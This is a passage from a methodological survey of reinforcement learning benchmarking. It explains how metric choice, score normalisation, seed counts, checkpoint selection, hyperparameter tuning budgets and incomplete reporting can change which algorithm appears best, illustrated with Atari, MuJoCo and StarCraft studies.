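| Interquartile mean (IQM) | drop the two lowest and two highest scores, average the other four | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | average shortfall from 1; a score above 1 counts as no shortfall | 0.25 | 0.31 | A |
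| Probability of improvement | chance of beating the other algorithm on a task picked at random | 37.5% | 62.5% | B |

A has the higher mean only because of task 8. Without that task, B leads by 0.74 to 0.71. A would have the higher mean with any score above 1.8 on task 8, but its median and IQM would be the same whether it scored 1.8 or 1,800.

The optimality gap also favors A, for a different reason. B fails completely on task 1 and almost completely on task 2. The IQM drops both failures, while the optimality gap counts them in full and caps B's scores on the other tasks at the human level. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) chose the mean for their experiments partly because it includes the worst results, which matter to anyone who needs a reliable algorithm.

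With several runs per task, researchers usually compute the mean and median from each task's average score. The IQM instead pools the runs from all tasks and averages the middle half of the scores, which is 1,300 of 2,600 scores for 100 runs on each of 26 games. The probability of improvement compares every run of one algorithm with every run of the other on the same task, counts a tie as half a win, and averages over tasks.

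A performance profile shows more than any single number because it plots, for each threshold τ, the fraction of runs that score above τ. In the example, all of A's scores are above 0.4, but only six of B's are. Above 1.1, B has three scores and A has one. Above 2, A has one and B has none. If one algorithm's curve were higher everywhere, that algorithm would do better here on the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap. When the curves cross, as they do here, the winner depends on what the reader values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports such a crossing on Atari, where IQN did better than Rainbow at thresholds above twice the human score and worse below.

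Outliers have affected Atari comparisons from the start. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the benchmark, compared five learning methods. LSH looked far better than the rest on the mean, but its whole advantage came from a single game, Zaxxon. *The Reactor* (2017) reports that ten high-scoring games typically explain more than half of the variance between algorithms in the mean over 57 games. It also points out that the median has the opposite fault of effectively ignoring very easy and very hard games.

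### How a third algorithm can decide between two others

Zaxxon could dominate the mean because nothing limited the size of a normalised score. One remedy is to rescale each task by the best and worst algorithms in the comparison:

*z* = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

Every score then lies between 0 and 1. But the scale now depends on which algorithms the researcher included. Suppose A scores 10 and 50 on two tasks, and B scores 8 and 60. With only these two in the comparison, each gets a 1 on the task it wins and a 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5. Adding a third algorithm, C, breaks the tie:

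| C's raw scores | A's normalised scores | B's normalised scores | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 0 | 1 and 0.83 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0 and 49 | 1 and 0.09 | 0.80 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

A's and B's scores are the same in both cases, and C comes last on both tasks each time. A very low score from C widens the scale on that task, which shrinks the normalised difference between A and B. B's ten-point lead on the second task becomes 0.17 when C scores 0 there, but 0.91 when C scores 49. As long as C is the worst on both tasks, A wins if C's score on the second task is less than 10 plus five times its score on the first. A researcher could therefore decide the winner by choosing a weak baseline that readers would be unlikely to question.

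*Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on benchmarking optimisation algorithms, gives a formal test for this fault. A method of analysis has the fault if removing other algorithms from the comparison can change the result for A and B. Bellemare and colleagues noted another drawback of this scale, which is that one of their methods scored a perfect 1.0 on the game Venture although no method came close to human play. They recommended using the scale only alongside others.

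Most Atari papers avoid the problem by using fixed references, as in the eight-task example. They compute (score − random score) / (human score − random score), so adding an algorithm cannot change the others' scores. The references still act as weights on the tasks. If random play scores 0 on both tasks and a human scores 10 and 100, A beats B by 0.75 to 0.70. If the human scores 40 and 100, B wins by 0.40 to 0.375. As Castro notes, the Atari "human" is one games tester employed for the 2015 DQN paper. This reference is arbitrary, but it was not chosen by the inventor of the new algorithm.

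Benchmarks without such a tester need another reference score. In their comparison of algorithms that learn from recorded data, Omi and colleagues give a normalised score of 1 to the average return in each dataset, which is the level of the person or program that recorded it. The same raw improvement therefore raises the normalised score more on a dataset recorded by a weak player.

Jordan and colleagues show how much the scale can matter by ranking eight algorithms from the same results using two normalisations. A performance ratio divides a score by the baseline's average, after subtracting the lowest possible score from both. A performance percentile is the fraction of the baseline's runs that the score equals or beats. If a baseline always scores 100 and the lowest possible score is 0, an algorithm that always scores 101 has a ratio of 1.01 but a percentile of 1.

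| Algorithm | Rank by percentile | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q-Parl2 | 2 | 8 |
| AC-Parl2 | 3 | 3 |
| AC-Scaled | 5 | 1 |
| NAC-TD | 7 | 4 |

Q-Parl2 drops from second to last, and AC-Scaled climbs from fifth to first. Both rankings use unequal weights, which Jordan and colleagues took from an imaginary game in which one player picks a mix of algorithms and the other picks the tasks and baselines that make the mix look worst. These adversarial weights are meant to stop an algorithm from coming first merely because the weights favour it, but they do not determine which normalisation to use.

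*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that, when all environments are weighted equally, including many slight variants of one task gives that task extra weight. In a benchmark of six nearly identical mazes and two robot tasks, the mazes would get three-quarters of the total weight.

### One hundred runs on Atari 100k

Even when researchers agree on a scale and metric, a few lucky runs can put the wrong algorithm first. Agarwal and colleagues measured this risk on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents only 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most papers had reported three or five runs per game, and a few had reported 10 or 20. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

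The medians varied so much between samples that published differences could easily be due to chance. OTR and DER are both versions of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data. The published scores put OTR ahead, but the larger experiment suggested that DER is better. SPR, which also trains its network to predict its own future internal representations, kept its lead. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the expected median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its lead of about 0.08 over the next best algorithm, a version of DrQ.

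Two other published gains, those of CURL and SUNRISE over DER, came largely from a difference in scoring. The CURL and SUNRISE papers reported the best scores reached during training, while DER's reported score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its result rose far above CURL's published one. The change in scoring also explained much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

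Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM with a stratified bootstrap confidence interval. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between repetitions of an experiment by reusing the runs already collected:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of all the drawn runs together.
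3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that step 1 draws runs separately for each task, so every task keeps its share of the runs. On the full Atari benchmark of 200 million frames, these intervals weakened some familiar claims. C51's interval overlapped heavily with that of DQN trained with a newer optimiser, although researchers had generally considered C51 much better than DQN. The order of the algorithms also changed with the metric.

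The bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, so it cannot include a result that did not occur in them. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and about 30% of the runs failed. A researcher who ran it only three times would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no failures, and one who ran it five times would have a 17% chance. If no run failed, the bootstrap interval would be narrow and would not account for the possibility of failure.

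### How many seeds does a reliable ranking need?

Jordan and colleagues tested how often bootstrap intervals miss the true values. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 environments and treated the results as the true values. The environments, which included Mountain Car, pole balancing, pinball mazes and grid worlds, were small and needed little enough compute to allow this many runs. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and environment, and counted the misses. The score was the return of the final policy, and the algorithms had no hyperparameters left to tune.

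The intervals were supposed to hold for all eight algorithms at once in 95% of experiments, so Jordan and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction. They divided the 5% error rate by 8 × 14 = 112, which made each interval a 99.96% interval. Intervals from small samples still failed too often. They conclude that, with equal weights, researchers need at least 100 seeds to trust the intervals, but the caption to their plot gives 50 for equal weights and 100 when only the weights on environments are adversarial. Both numbers are far above the one, three or five seeds that they found in highly cited papers.

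A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful. At 100 seeds, the average width was 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial weights, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Fully adversarial weights gave valid intervals with very few seeds, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues estimate that identifying the best algorithm under such weights could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm dominates everywhere.

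They counted two algorithms as separated only if their intervals did not overlap, which is a strict test. Two independent 95% intervals with the same standard error *e* stop overlapping when the scores differ by 3.92*e*. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.77*e*, so it can detect the same difference with half as many runs.

Other researchers have found that far fewer runs are enough for easier questions. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for one algorithm's IQM on Atari 100k were reasonably accurate with as few as ten runs. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN on a small navigation task needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. None of these numbers is enough to rank eight algorithms at once, and no fixed number of seeds suits every comparison.

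The number depends mainly on how close the algorithms are. Let *s* be the standard deviation between runs, *δ* the true average difference between two algorithms, and *M* the number of tasks. If scores are roughly normal, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about

*n* = 15.7 × *s*² / (*M* × *δ*²)

runs per algorithm on each task. A difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs on one task but only about three on 26 tasks. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 60 runs even on 26 tasks. Jordan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations: adding environments reduced the uncertainty, while similar algorithms needed many more seeds.

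They conclude that reliable benchmarking often takes too much computation, since moving from a few seeds to 100 multiplies the computation needed by 20 to 50. They would prefer that researchers soften their claims about rankings and add small experiments on how an algorithm works. Pooling results from many tasks is more promising than they suggest when one algorithm has a large advantage, but the leading methods often differ only slightly.

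### When in training to measure

Agents often get worse at some points in training, so the same run can have several defensible scores. The final score measures the agent at the end of training, and the best-checkpoint score measures its best saved version. The area under the learning curve, divided by the length of training, gives the average return over the whole run, which favours agents that learn quickly. Tanaka and Mahmood use an average of this kind.

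Suppose a fast algorithm climbs steadily to 0.6 in the first tenth of training and stays there, while a slow one climbs steadily from 0 to 1.0 over the full length. The slow algorithm has the higher final score, 1.0 to 0.6, but the fast one has the higher average score over training, 0.57 to 0.50. If the researcher had stopped halfway, the fast algorithm would have led on both metrics. The slow one would have led on both if training had lasted twice as long and it had stayed at 1.0.

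Training lengths on Atari vary far more than that. The DQN paper used 200 million frames, and Atari 100k uses 400,000. Castro lists other papers that used 4, 40 or 100 million, mostly to save computation. He also cites a 2024 study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues in which the ranking was highly sensitive to this choice. Castro argues that the research question should determine the length, as do Patterson and colleagues. A short limit makes sense for studying how much an agent can learn from two hours of play, but less sense if the researcher stopped because the new algorithm was ahead.

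The best score among an agent's checkpoints is biased upwards. If the agent's true performance stays constant and each of 20 checkpoints is tested with a standard error of *e*, the best score will be 1.87*e* too high on average. With 100 checkpoints it will be 2.51*e* too high, so saving more checkpoints raises the score without improving the agent. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this bias, as it did for an agent's worst levels.

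In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing a checkpoint is worthwhile. They trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each, and used 500 fixed starting positions to estimate the true return of every policy produced during training. They then compared three rules that software libraries use: keep the last policy, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one that does best in separate validation episodes. Validation used five episodes per test and added about 20% overhead to training.

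Validation found a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons. Training episodes were a poor basis for choosing a policy, partly because they mix results from several successive policies. The benefit of validation depended on how far the agent's performance had dropped from its best, and after the largest drops the validated policy always beat the last one. On a scale where 0 means no drop and 1 means performance fell to the run's average or below, the median drop was 0.02 on a lunar landing task and 0.44 on a two-legged walking robot.

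Reporting the best checkpoint helps unstable algorithms most and can move them up a ranking. This is appropriate if an engineer can test saved agents before installing one, but if a robot keeps learning at work, its performance in bad periods matters too. Echevarrieta and colleagues tested only PPO, so their results don't show how often reporting the best checkpoint reverses a comparison between algorithms.

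The discount factor *γ* can also decide a comparison when agents are trained on discounted return but scored on undiscounted return. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points after 10 steps or 30 points after 200 steps, but not both. With *γ* = 0.99, the options are worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.0 and 30 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 4.0, so the agent correctly takes the 10 points and gets the lower reported score. With *γ* = 0.999, they are worth 9.9 and 24.6, so the agent waits for the 30 points.

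An algorithm can therefore lose a comparison even if it did well on the objective it was trained on, because it was scored on a different one. Castro asks researchers to report the discount factors used in training and in scoring, and to use the same scoring discount for every algorithm. The training discount can reasonably differ, since a lower value often makes learning easier and some algorithms use several at once. But changing it for only one algorithm changes that algorithm's objective as well as how fast it learns.

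### What a confidence interval leaves out

Individual runs can differ widely even when the confidence interval around their average is narrow, because the interval shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows while the spread between runs stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks, and only about 32% of the sets of scores were consistent with a normal distribution. Some had two peaks, one for success and one for failure. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which shows what might happen to someone who can do only one run.

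The usual intervals also treat the list of tasks as fixed, because the stratified bootstrap does not resample the tasks. Castro's conflicting rankings of DQN and Rainbow all came with such intervals.

In the eight-task example, if every run of the same algorithm on the same task gave the same score, the bootstrap interval around A's mean lead of 0.90 would have zero width. If we also resampled the eight tasks with replacement, about 34% of the draws would leave out task 8, and without it the two algorithms are nearly level. Agarwal and colleagues resampled tasks as well as runs on real data and got much wider intervals. Those intervals are only a rough guide, because they treat the benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of tasks, and nobody chose the Atari games at random.

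Castro's alternative is to compare algorithms game by game. An average can hide that an algorithm helps on one kind of game and hurts on another. Rankings on individual games also shift with hyperparameters.

There is a good statistical case for aggregates, though. With five runs per game, most single-game comparisons are too noisy to show which algorithm is better, while the average over 57 games can detect a small but general improvement. Testing all 57 games separately at the 5% level would also produce about three false differences between identical algorithms. A researcher who looks through 57 results can usually find some games with a gain and a plausible story about what they have in common, and choosing an aggregate in advance prevents this. An aggregate suits a claim that an algorithm is better on the benchmark as a whole, but a claim about why it is better needs results from the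 individual games.

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues used a method between the two. For each pair of algorithms, they counted the games on which one was significantly better than the other at the 1% level. This count ignores the size of each win, so no single game can dominate it, but it can exaggerate small differences. LSH had looked far better than the other four methods on the mean because of Zaxxon, but by this count it lost to three of them, by 34 games to 18, 36 to 17 and 36 to 15.

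## What makes the tuning of competing algorithms fair?

The statistics in the previous section describe algorithms whose hyperparameters someone has already chosen. The way they were chosen can alone make one algorithm appear better than another. Suppose algorithms A and B are equally good and their hyperparameters make no difference. A's inventor tries 20 settings of A, with one run each, and reports the best score. B gets one run with its default setting.

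### The best of 20 trials against one default run

Let *s* be the standard deviation between runs. The best of A's 20 scores, like the best of 20 checkpoints, is on average 1.87*s* too high, so A is expected to lead B's single run by that much. A also wins about 95% of the time, because A has 20 of the 21 runs and each is equally likely to score highest. Averaging five runs per setting would only reduce the expected lead to 0.84*s*.

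The remedy is again to score the winning setting only on fresh seeds, which reduces A's expected lead to zero. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) follows this practice, tuning on seeds 100 to 109 and, in most experiments, evaluating on seeds 1 to 10. *ULTHO* (2025), which introduces a method for tuning PPO, instead lets the bias favor its competitors. It scores those that need several training runs by their highest observed score, but its own method by the return at the end of training.

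Hyperparameters usually do affect performance, and in that case re-running A's best setting with fresh seeds doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose the true averages of different settings have a standard deviation of τ, and B's default is no better than a typical setting. A's best trial beats B by 1.87√(τ² + *s*²) on average, and fresh runs of the same setting beat B by 1.87τ²/√(τ² + *s*²). With τ = *s*, these leads are 2.64*s* and 1.32*s*. Re-running removes the half of the lead that came from luck. The rest is a real, repeatable difference between A's chosen setting and B's default, but B would have gained just as much from 20 trials of its own.

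Each extra tuning trial raises the expected best score by less than the one before. Going from one trial to 20 raises it by 1.87 standard deviations, while going from 20 to 100 adds 0.64. Giving a neglected baseline 20 trials instead of one therefore does more for fairness than increasing its trials from 20 to 100.

Trials are also wasted if the search range leaves out the good values. The guide by Patterson and colleagues shows a curve of performance against one hyperparameter that may not include the best value. Omi and colleagues checked for this problem in their comparison of ten algorithms. They compared how often the best tenth of trials and all trials had a hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges probably did not limit the algorithms' performance.

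### Networks, codebases and seeds

Researchers began to take these problems seriously after Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much such choices change the results of standard algorithms. They tested PPO, TRPO, DDPG (which learns from stored experience) and ACKTR (which, like TRPO, limits each update) on simulated robots, changing one thing at a time and usually doing five runs each.

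| What changed | Algorithm and task | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network: two layers of 64 units, or layers of 400 and 300 | PPO on Hopper | 2,790 or 61 |
| The same change | DDPG on Hopper | 1,632 or 1,419 |
| Codebase: original, rllab or OpenAI Baselines | TRPO on half-cheetah | 1,939, 834 or 205 |
| Codebase: OpenAI Baselines, rllabplusplus or rllab | DDPG on half-cheetah | 4,198, 2,771 or 1,573 |

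The first two rows show why identical settings do not make a comparison fair. PPO beats DDPG on Hopper by over 1,100 points with the small network but loses by over 1,300 with the large one. Henderson and colleagues found that the large network made each of PPO's updates change the policy about 34 times as much, and suggested that PPO might need a different learning rate or limit on its updates to compensate. PPO's score of 61 with the large network therefore reflects an untuned setting and is weak evidence of what it can do with a network of that size.

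The codebases performed differently with the same hyperparameters because of implementation details that papers often leave out. Reward scale also affected results, though its effect varied between tasks. Many papers multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1 during training, but on half-cheetah, factors below 0.01 could stop it from learning.

The winner also depended on the task. With default settings, DDPG came first of the four algorithms on half-cheetah, with 5,037 points, and last on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer.

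Henderson and colleagues tested the effect of seeds by running TRPO ten times on half-cheetah with the same settings and dividing the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves still differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so this one division shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often it would.

One recommendation is to tune a baseline's hyperparameters until it at least matches its originally published performance. This sets a useful minimum, but only for tasks with a published score.

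### SimPLe against Rainbow

Atari 100k began with a comparison in which the tuning of the baseline decided the result. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. SimPLe learns to predict a game's next screen and reward, then trains PPO mostly inside its own predictions. They reported that it learned faster than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games, and more than ten times as fast on Freeway. They chose the games partly by score, keeping those on which SimPLe or Rainbow beat random play.

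According to an appendix, Kaiser and colleagues tuned five of Rainbow's hyperparameters by training five agents per setting on Pong for a million steps and keeping the setting with the best average performance. But the comparison with SimPLe allowed only 100,000 steps, on 26 games. After a million steps, Rainbow scored 20.6 out of a possible 21 on Pong, so good settings could hardly differ in their final scores. With the chosen setting, Rainbow collected 20,000 steps of experience before it started learning, a fifth of the 100,000 allowed in the comparison. Kaiser and colleagues used the standard settings for PPO, the other baseline.

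Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. Rainbow replays stored moves, and these are as accurate as the predictions of a perfect model would be for the same moves. An imperfect learned model that generates moves from the same situations should not do better. They adapted Rainbow to the short benchmark with three main changes:

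- The network learned after every step instead of every fourth.
- Its estimates of future reward used 20 steps of real rewards instead of three.
- Learning began after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

The table of hyperparameters also lists a smaller network and a higher learning rate. This version, later known as DER, had a median score about 25% higher than SimPLe's. According to the text, it won on 17 of the 26 games, although the table of scores shows 16. A version that used five steps of real rewards instead of 20 did much worse than DER but still about as well as SimPLe, so the result did not depend on one lucky value.

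A later version of the SimPLe paper trains the prediction model five times as long and reports that SimPLe and DER each win 13 games. In the same paper's scores, this improved SimPLe beats the paper's own tuned Rainbow on 20 of the 26 games. Re-tuning the baseline therefore turned a 20 to 6 lead into a tie, without a new algorithm. The tie removes the evidence that SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow could, but it does not show that learned models are useless.

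### Do good settings carry over?

Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow on one game at one training length and assumed the setting would also suit other games and a different length. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested both assumptions with about 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN for the same benchmark, on the 26 games. Agents trained for either 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) or 40 million frames, with five seeds each.

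For each hyperparameter, they ranked its possible values under each condition and measured how far the ranks moved. A value's movement is its highest rank minus its lowest, divided by the number of values minus one. The average over all values is the hyperparameter's consistency score, where 0 means the order is the same under every condition. Suppose three learning rates rank first, second and third on one game, and third, second and first on another. Their movements are 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.67. Values whose results overlap share an average rank, which keeps small random differences from counting as disagreement.

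Good settings mostly carried over between the two agents, with every score below 0.5. Both agents derive from the same learning method, so this may not hold for less similar algorithms. Good settings mostly did not carry over between training lengths. Even the ranking of values for Adam's ε, a small constant meant only to keep the optimiser numerically stable, changed between the short and long runs.

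Disagreement was greatest between games. The best batch sizes on Kangaroo could be the worst on Gopher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues therefore question the common practice of tuning on three to five games, then testing on the full suite. The researcher's choice of tuning games can help or hurt an algorithm's results, even if the evaluation covers every game.

### Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

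Two algorithms can have the same top score even though one needs careful tuning on every task and the other does not. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference:

sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score of the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose setting 1 scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and setting 2 scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning on each task separately averages (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single setting is setting 2, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

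The experiment applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or learning signals. Some researchers had expected such rescaling to make tuning easier. Each algorithm was run 200 times on each of five simulated robots with each of 625 settings of four hyperparameters, for over 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity.

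Three variants rescaled the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, but sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score in the two that divide the advantage by the spread of recent returns. By the formula, these two therefore scored lower than plain PPO when one setting had to be used for all five robots, even though they beat it when tuned on each robot separately.

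Adkins and colleagues also count how many hyperparameters a user must tune on each task to reach 95% of the peak score. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one requires tuning a single hyperparameter and the other requires tuning dozens.

The sensitivity measure itself depends on researchers' choices. Adding tasks on which every setting works can make an algorithm look less sensitive, and a coarser search can change the result. Adkins and colleagues dropped settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that did not diverge, which makes an occasionally unstable setting look better than it is. When they left out one robot at a time, the variants' positions relative to PPO mostly stayed the same.

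### One setting for every task

A benchmark can turn the single-setting score into a rule. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose four steps for each algorithm:

1. Run every hyperparameter setting a few times on every task. Three runs can be enough.
2. Put the scores on a common scale. A score becomes the fraction of all results on that task, from every algorithm and setting, that fall below it.
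3. Average these values over the tasks and pick the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times on every task, for example 100, and report the new scores.

The scale in step 2 depends on which algorithms and settings the researcher included, so a third algorithm can again decide between two others.

The benchmark's designers tested it on six small tasks with four algorithms: two kinds of DQN and two simpler learners with hand-designed features. They ran every setting 250 times, treated the results as the true performance, and drew smaller samples from them to simulate 10,000 papers. When the simulated researchers tuned separately on each task with three runs per setting, they ranked the four algorithms wrongly 54% of the time on Cliff World and 47% on Acrobot. With thirty runs per setting, they still ranked them wrongly 14% of the time on Cliff World and 22% on Acrobot.

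With one setting for all tasks, three tuning runs per setting and 250 final runs, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. This result is not directly comparable with one for a single task, because algorithms are easier to rank by their average over six tasks. The designers say that the benchmark's conclusions about individual tasks are less reliable.

Each run took 20 minutes for DQN and two minutes for a simpler learner. Tuning covered 48 settings for each kind of DQN and 72 for each simpler learner. Running every setting three times on each of six tasks took 662 hours of processor time, and the final 250 runs of each learner on each task took another 1,100 hours. Separate tuning with ten runs per setting would have taken 2,208 hours and still produced errors. The designers estimated that a complete experiment costs about $40.

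They also tested tuning on some of the tasks and evaluating on all of them, which takes less computation. With two randomly chosen tuning tasks and three runs per setting, the order of the algorithms was correct in only about 40% of simulated papers. Even tuning on four of the six tasks with 100 runs per setting was not enough to separate the two simpler learners. This agrees with Obando-Ceron and colleagues' doubts about tuning on a handful of Atari games.

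Some algorithms scored almost 0.4 lower on the 0-to-1 scale when they had to use one setting for every task than when they were tuned for each task separately. One kind of DQN did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander because its best overall setting did poorly on those tasks but well on others. Such a failure may not matter to an engineer who has only one task and time to tune for it.

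Patterson and colleagues admit that their benchmark is "not perfectly resilient to gaming with extensive hyperparameter tuning". A laboratory could try 1,000 settings of its own algorithm and 50 of each baseline, or revise its algorithm after every round until it came first. The advantage would persist on fresh seeds, because the chosen setting really would be better on those tasks. The rule limits how closely a researcher can fit an algorithm to each task, but it does not equalise the tuning effort across algorithms.

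### Four standards of fairness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving every algorithm its own search space and "a comparable opportunity to perform well". Researchers can interpret "comparable" in at least four ways.

| Standard | What each algorithm gets | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | the same number of settings | algorithms with few hyperparameters, and slow ones |
| Equal compute | the same processor time | fast algorithms |
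| Published defaults | the setting its inventor recommends | algorithms tuned on similar tasks at a similar length |
| Best effort | as much tuning as it takes | the algorithm the experimenters know best, and large laboratories |

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gave each algorithm 250 tuning trials. On a simple grid, 250 trials cover about four values for each of four hyperparameters, but only two values for each of eight. By Adkins and colleagues' count, DQN has 16 hyperparameters and Rainbow has 25, so the same number of trials searches Rainbow's options less thoroughly. The study also stopped trials early if they fell behind the median of previous trials, which favors settings that learn quickly at first.

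Giving each algorithm equal compute would reverse part of this advantage. In the six-task benchmark, a simpler learner could try ten settings in the time DQN needed for one. SimPLe would also be at a disadvantage, since it trains on 15.2 million simulated steps, while DER replays 3.2 million stored ones. Equal compute makes sense if users are short of computation. On a physical robot, time on the machine is scarcer, so giving each algorithm the same number of real steps would make more sense.

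Published defaults require no tuning and prevent experimenters from deliberately neglecting a baseline. But a new algorithm's defaults are usually chosen for the tasks in the paper that introduces it, while the baseline's may have been chosen for other tasks. Rainbow's defaults were meant for 200 million frames and did badly at 400,000 frames. On the full-length Atari benchmark, the same defaults would give Rainbow an advantage over a new algorithm with untuned settings.

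Tuning each algorithm with best effort comes closest to measuring what it can do, but nobody can verify that the effort was equal. This approach works better when each algorithm has its own advocates, as when van Hasselt and colleagues responded to Kaiser and colleagues and each team improved the algorithm it favored, but a baseline has no such advocates once its inventors have moved on.

The right standard depends on the claim. To show that an algorithm works without tuning, researchers should test one setting on every task. To show that it can reach the highest score, they should tune every competitor extensively and report fresh runs. In either case, readers need to know the tuning budgets. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) lists the search space, the number of settings tried and the chosen setting for each method and task. It tried 16 settings of its own method on each of several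 maze tasks, a similar number for two baselines and many more for a third.

### Reporting a score for every budget

Researchers can show how an algorithm's score rises with tuning instead of choosing a single tuning budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for its method, BGP, on a maze task, following a protocol by Jackson and colleagues. It evaluates 60 settings of three hyperparameters, with 16 trained policies per setting. It then simulates a user who tests one policy at a time, dividing the tests between settings that have done well and those that have had few tries. The expected success rate reaches 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200.

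Such curves are most useful when they cross. If A scores 0.70 without tuning and 0.75 after 100 trials, while B rises from 0.40 to 0.90, a researcher who reports only one budget can make either look better. With both curves, readers can compare A and B at their own budget. They also need to check what the budget includes. In BGP's curve, it is the number of test episodes, which excludes the training of the 960 policies from which the simulated user chooses.

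## What must a paper report for others to repeat and check its result?

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the paper reports each algorithm's tuning budget, the task parameters, reward versions, metrics and the other choices described so far. To see what papers omit, Gorsane and colleagues read 75 conference papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning accepted between 2016 and 2022. They recorded by hand how each paper evaluated its algorithms.

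Many of the papers reported results from a single environment, such as the StarCraft challenge, and from only a few of its maps. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and some did not explain how the researchers averaged their scores. Many also left out how often the researchers tested the agents during training, or how many episodes each test contained.

Those last two numbers affect how far a best-checkpoint score overstates an agent's ability. The most common set-up in the survey was a 32-episode test every 10,000 steps over two million steps of training, or 200 tests in total. A team whose true win rate was 50% throughout would score around 74% on its best test.

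### Published scores for QMIX on one map

Gorsane and colleagues also compared the win rates that different papers had reported for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their survey. The win rates differed widely on several StarCraft maps.

Gorsane and colleagues looked more closely at one map, MMM2. Part of the spread in reported win rates arose because some papers had used different versions of the environment or trained for longer. But papers that matched on both points, and on every implementation and evaluation detail they mentioned, still reported different win rates. They attribute some of the remaining spread to details that the papers left out.

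Chance probably explains some of the disagreement too. If two papers each average five runs of the same algorithm, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.63 times the standard deviation between runs. Readers would need the score of every run to tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

Error bars are less useful than they should be because researchers draw them in different ways. In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) reviewed the learning curves in a selection of influential papers. Depending on the paper, the shaded band around a curve showed one standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range of the runs or a 95% confidence interval. For five runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the full range would extend about 1.2*s* to each side and the confidence interval about 0.9*s*. Several papers did not explain their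 band or had none, and most of the papers that smoothed their curves gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the smoothing.

Authors can often supply information missing from their papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Raff that tried to replicate 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. This suggests that many failures came from poor reporting rather than false results, though authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

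### What 50 repositories do with failed runs

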